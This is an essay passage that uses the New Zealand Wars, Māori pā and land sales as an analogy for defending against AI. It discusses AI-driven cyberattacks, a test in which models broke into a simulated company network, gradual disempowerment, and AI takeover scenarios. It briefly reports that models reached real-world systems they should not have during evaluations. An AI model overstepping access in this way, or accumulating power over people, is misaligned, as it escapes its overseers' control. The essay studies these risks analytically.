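Māori had nearly forty years to prepare between their first battle with muskets and their first with British troops. People have had only a few years with the current kind of AI, but more than a billion now use it, so they may be gaining experience faster than Māori could. However, Māori who had learned to survive a 12-pounder gun knew roughly what a 32-pounder would do, while experience with one AI model may not apply to the next.

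Māori could also adapt because they could see the threat and survive it. The garrison of Ōhaeawai survived the bombardment with few losses and moved to a better fort, and messengers told other tribes what had worked. Defenders can learn from AI-assisted cyberattacks in much the same way, because most victims recover and can describe what happened. They could not learn this way from a disaster so large that nobody got a second attempt, or from a loss of control so gradual that nobody recognised it as an attack.

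A pā took fewer resources to build than to attack. Building one required a great deal of labour, but the materials were close at hand, whereas the British had to bring heavy guns and supplies across rough country. Whether defenders against AI would have a similar advantage depends on the kind of attack, and in computer security the resources needed to attack are falling fast.

A pā also depended on the enemy coming to it. Despard could have ignored Ōhaeawai, but he wanted a victory and attacked it. The much stronger works at Pāterangi were of little use once Cameron was willing to go round them. An attacker using AI over the internet has no reason to attack the best-defended organisation when it can search thousands of others for a weak one. A system that gained influence through trade or persuasion would not need to breach a defence. The comparison between a pā and a defence against AI is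 probably weakest here.

Finally, weapons changed slowly enough for pā builders to respond. Kawiti had five months between the siege of Ōhaeawai and the next campaign, and the British took about 15 years to bring rifled artillery into the wars. AI is changing much faster. One sign is how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found them falling about 25-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3-fold on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, an attack that only a rich organisation can afford would cost about a twenty-seventh as much after three years.

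### Old defences and faster attacks

Computer security offers some evidence about defending against AI, because attackers already use it. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents search more exhaustively than human attackers, work faster and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploit are old, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change.

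This is encouraging for defenders, and it partly resembles the history of the pā. Trenches remained useful against better guns, but an unfinished fort was dangerous for its defenders, as at Te Ranga. The NCSC similarly thinks AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics.

A week later the agency published a more worrying assessment. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many good security practices, and its designers planted no flaws in it. Models solved it the first time it was used. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end, at $429 each. GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest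 of the three models tested, never succeeded. All three had come out since July.

Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error gave the models more access than the designers intended. The NCSC therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It expects freely available models to reach a similar level during 2027, and now wants organisations to fix the most exposed weaknesses within hours instead of days.

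The two findings are compatible because the November one describes the attacks criminals were making, while the December one describes what the best models could do in a test. Together they suggest that familiar defences still work against most attackers, but defenders should not count on this for long.

Defenders can also use AI, though so far less freely. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, the NCSC's David Chismon argues that automated defences are not yet mature enough to keep pace. The attackers' advantage may be temporary. In the New Zealand Wars the advantage moved back and forth as each side learned from the last battle, and we cannot tell from a few months of evidence where it will settle in computer security.

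### Numbers and the loss of the land

Pā helped Māori win battles, but the Kīngitanga could not replace its losses as the Crown did. If people ever had to resist AI systems, they might be in a worse position than the Kīngitanga. A regiment needed years of training and months at sea, whereas a developer that has trained a model can start another copy with the same skills within minutes.

Hardware limits AI systems, since a large population of them would need its own supply line of chips and electricity, which for now people build and maintain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual spending would be about 90 times what it was in 2023. Dependence on a supply line is a weakness, but not always a fatal one. Cameron's army nearly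 had to retreat when a single steamer sank, but its reserves allowed it to stay.

The loss of the Māori economic base may be the more useful half of the comparison. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Companies that profit could also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to correct.

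Land sales in New Zealand are a better guide than battles to how humans could gradually lose influence to AI without being attacked. Māori lost far more land through purchase than through confiscation. Many of the sales followed the rules of the Native Land Court, and sellers often had good reasons to accept. Forts could not prevent these losses, because buyers did not have to attack anyone. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) describes this kind of loss but does not use the New Zealand example.

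The parallel is imperfect because a hapū that sold its land lost the farms that fed it, whereas people who stopped working might still own shares in AI companies or receive income from taxes on those companies. They would then depend on governments continuing to enforce those rights after human labour had lost most of its value. The Māori experience gives some reason to worry, since the Crown wrote the property law that made Māori land easier to sell.

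A gradual takeover would not need an AI system with aims of its own, because people who control powerful technology could carry it out. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares technology companies to the East India Company, the British trading firm that slowly took over much of India. She sees the same pattern in how quickly DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, became part of American public life. This kind of takeover would resemble the New Zealand case more than a war with machines would, because settlers and ministers also pursued their interests through laws, loans and contracts.

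### The case against the analogy

One objection is that AI does not need territory. Settlers came to New Zealand to farm, which explains much of what they did. A language model does not need land to feed itself or raise a family, and it usually acts only when someone gives it a task.

People who take the risk seriously reply that a system could come into conflict with humans over resources whatever its final goal, because money, electricity and computing power are useful for almost anything. A system can also cause trouble while carrying out a task. Chismon's warning followed a summer in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. These incidents show that a model can reach systems it should not without having a colonist's motives, but they do not show that any model has the goal of holding power. The reply makes conflict conceivable,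 but the colonial comparison adds little evidence that it is likely.

A second objection is that AI systems may have no common purpose. Rival companies build them, and copies of the same model work for people with opposing interests. Kokotajlo answers that the conquistadors were also divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought one another. He expects AI systems to be good at coordinating even while they compete.

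The Crown was divided too. London complained about the cost of the war, and Grey's ministers objected to his plans for the confiscated land. But the governor, the ministers and the army all wanted British authority to prevail, just as the conquistadors all wanted Spanish rule and a share of the gold. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", but it is still unknown whether AI systems would be.

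The comparison can also mislead by making AI seem too much like a human opponent. Kawiti and Puhirake succeeded partly because British officers were impatient, worried about their reputations and slow to take advice. Cameron learned within a few months in the Waikato to go round a strong line when he could. A system that planned better than its opponents might never make the mistake the pā depended on, so the Māori victories are better evidence about resisting an opponent with better equipment than about resisting one that is more intelligent.

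The most important difference favours humans. Māori had no say in whether Britain built steamships or rifled guns, but people design AI systems, decide how to train them and choose whether to release them. People can also pass laws before a dangerous system exists, and they own the buildings that house the machines AI runs on.

Competition can make such limits hard to keep. A tribe that refused to buy muskets in the 1820s would have been vulnerable to neighbours who had them, and a company or country that holds back on AI may fear the same. The comparison is only partly fair, because the tribes had no common government and little warning. States can negotiate and inspect one another, and they have limited some weapons by treaty.

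New Zealand also shows the risk of relying on promises made in advance. The Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed Māori their lands when settlers were a small minority. Once settlers outnumbered Māori, the parliament they controlled authorised the confiscation of Māori land despite the guarantee. Limits on AI would be safer if they were backed by institutions that could still enforce them after the balance of power had changed. People are better placed to build such institutions now than Māori were in 1840, because people still make the laws and run the courts.
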